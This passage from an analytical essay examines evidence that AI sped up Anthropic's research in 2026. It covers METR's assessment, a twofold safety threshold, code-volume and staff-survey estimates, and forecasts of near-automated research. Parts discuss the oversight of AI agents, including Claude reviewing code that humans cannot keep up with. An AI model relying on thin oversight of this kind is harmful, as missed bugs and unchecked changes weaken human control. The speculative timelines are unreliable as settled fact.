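I think Tadepalli is right that research compute is a large missing factor, but how much to attribute to compute rather than AI depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the purchase is also an effect of AI. The distinction matters for what happens next because a company can give every researcher a better model in a day, while new data centres take years. If much of the doubling came from moving existing chips into research, the company can't keep repeating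 that.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up progress became stronger during 2026. In April it said the speed-up was "well short of" a doubling. In its August risk report it acknowledged a significant speed-up, though still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and added that the company might plausibly have passed twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

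The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

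OpenAI has made similar claims in less detail. Its policy document *Democratic governance of Frontier AI*, released at about the same time as *When AI builds itself*, reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems", in the broad sense of the term.

*When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Claude's success rate on its most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though another copy of Claude judged the sessions.

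Both companies have reasons to impress investors, and Anthropic is also asking governments to prepare for slower AI development. But Anthropic did not reward its engineers for writing more lines of code, and METR's access gives Anthropic's acceleration figures some outside support.

### What can code volume and staff surveys show?

Anthropic says the figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what the figure does imply.

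Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If code and other work matter equally, producing eight times as much code raises research output per person by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain stays close to threefold if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work, because the amount of code depends on how much time people spend coding as well as how fast they code. If other work limits progress, researchers cut coding to 17% of their time, so AI must make coding 23 times as fast to produce that much code. If code can replace most other work, they spend 95% of their time coding, and AI makes coding only about four times as fast.

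If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. If that applied at Anthropic, the gain would be about twofold. Some of the extra code may have little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have built by hand.

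Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate of the gain from coding agents alone. Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup in software progress of only about 1.7 times from that gain if compute doesn't change. AI's help with other work, better models since the spring and more research compute could raise the total to METR's figure. But it is hard to get from 2.5 to Cotra's 10 without assuming a very large change in a few months.

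Surveys of staff give higher numbers and deserve less weight. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. According to Cotra, informal reports from staff put the gain from internal models at about 12 times by the autumn. Her own estimate is close, at 10, but this agreement is weak support because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

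Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds the survey's fourfold figure very unlikely if it means serial labour acceleration. If Anthropic's AI tools did provide that acceleration, the company would be indifferent between keeping them and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour would also speed up software progress about 2.1 times with no extra compute, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling overall progress. Overall progress differs from software progress because it also includes training compute, but the survey answers were probably too high.

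Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can spend the time they save on less valuable work. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

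Code counts and surveys can show that people work differently and roughly how much faster they do simpler tasks, but not whether these changes make the next model better. A laboratory could produce eight times as much code while testing the same number of good ideas.

### Which route is at work?

Most public evidence points to ordinary automation, in which AI does work that engineers and researchers used to do, and does it faster. In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

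Its examples fit that description. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two or three days. In another case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much sooner the next model arrived.

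This kind of automation is not one of the three routes. An AI can write a training program ten times as fast as a person without learning from data any more efficiently. It could still help researchers find a better learning rule by letting them test more ideas.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has found a new learning rule. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program made the same learning happen faster, as AlphaEvolve's kernel did for Gemini. But the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't found one, because Anthropic removed information that could accelerate other developers from METR's report, and a much better learning rule would be that sort of information. Ordinary gains could also explain the result. Epoch AI suggests that most past software progress may have come from better data, and AI can help write, filter and check training data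 without changing how the model learns from it.

Teamwork between agents probably contributes something, since engineers at Anthropic now give agents hours of work that those agents can pass on to others. The amount is unknown. If groups of AIs lose efficiency at the rate Ord estimated, it would take between 27 and 100 agents to match one worker who is ten times as fast. Anthropic has the chips to run that many for each researcher, but nobody has published a comparison of its research using large groups of agents and using single agents.

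Anthropic has published one test relevant to better allocation of research effort. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

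This suggests that Claude's judgement has improved. But Anthropic chose moments when the human choice had gone badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than researchers in general. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of about eight points. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is much easier than deciding which idea deserves a month of a laboratory's chips. Agents showed poor judgement in that larger kind of decision when tested on whole research projects.

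Outsiders could tell the routes apart if they had a list of the improvements that went into Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, with each one's compute multiplier and a record of who or what proposed it. If the list grew longer but people still proposed most of the entries, ordinary automation would explain the acceleration. A few very large multipliers proposed by AI would instead suggest that AI's own ideas were driving it. METR may have seen parts of such a record, but the public has not.

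### Forecasts and reasons for doubt

Mowshowitz says METR's assessment led many people to expect faster AI progress. He puts the present pace several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, an earlier forecast. Cotra writes that the assessment, taken at face value, points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, have projected.

Forecasts that changed because of METR's finding can't count as further evidence for it. Benjamin Todd instead extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that AI performs. Mowshowitz reports that, on this trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

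The extrapolations differ mainly in what they assume about the next doubling of the pace, and a single past doubling is too little evidence to choose between them. Suppose the pace of progress doubled over the past year. Fitting three years of progress at the old pace into six months would take six times that pace. If the pace kept doubling every year, it would reach that level in about the spring of 2028. If each doubling took half as long as the last, it would get there by the summer of 2027. If the first doubling came mostly from a single switch to coding agents, the pace might stay near twice the old one.

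Forecasters who doubted that AI development would accelerate quickly have recently underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no bottleneck or sharp decline in returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, and some may take more than a year to appear.

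The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change. A test on past failures of the company's website found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. This is useful because human engineers had missed all of those bugs, but about two thirds would still have passed both checks.

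Anthropic describes a possible future in which progress in AI abilities slows, perhaps because more data and computation can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because progress hasn't yet slowed in any of the abilities it measures. It also argues that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That seems true of the past few years of language models, but it is less clear for a new learning rule, which may look worse than the existing one until someone has worked on it for a long time.

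Better public figures could settle part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. The compute figures would help show whether Anthropic expanded its experiments as fast as Tadepalli assumes. They would be most useful if they started before October 2025, when the acceleration began.
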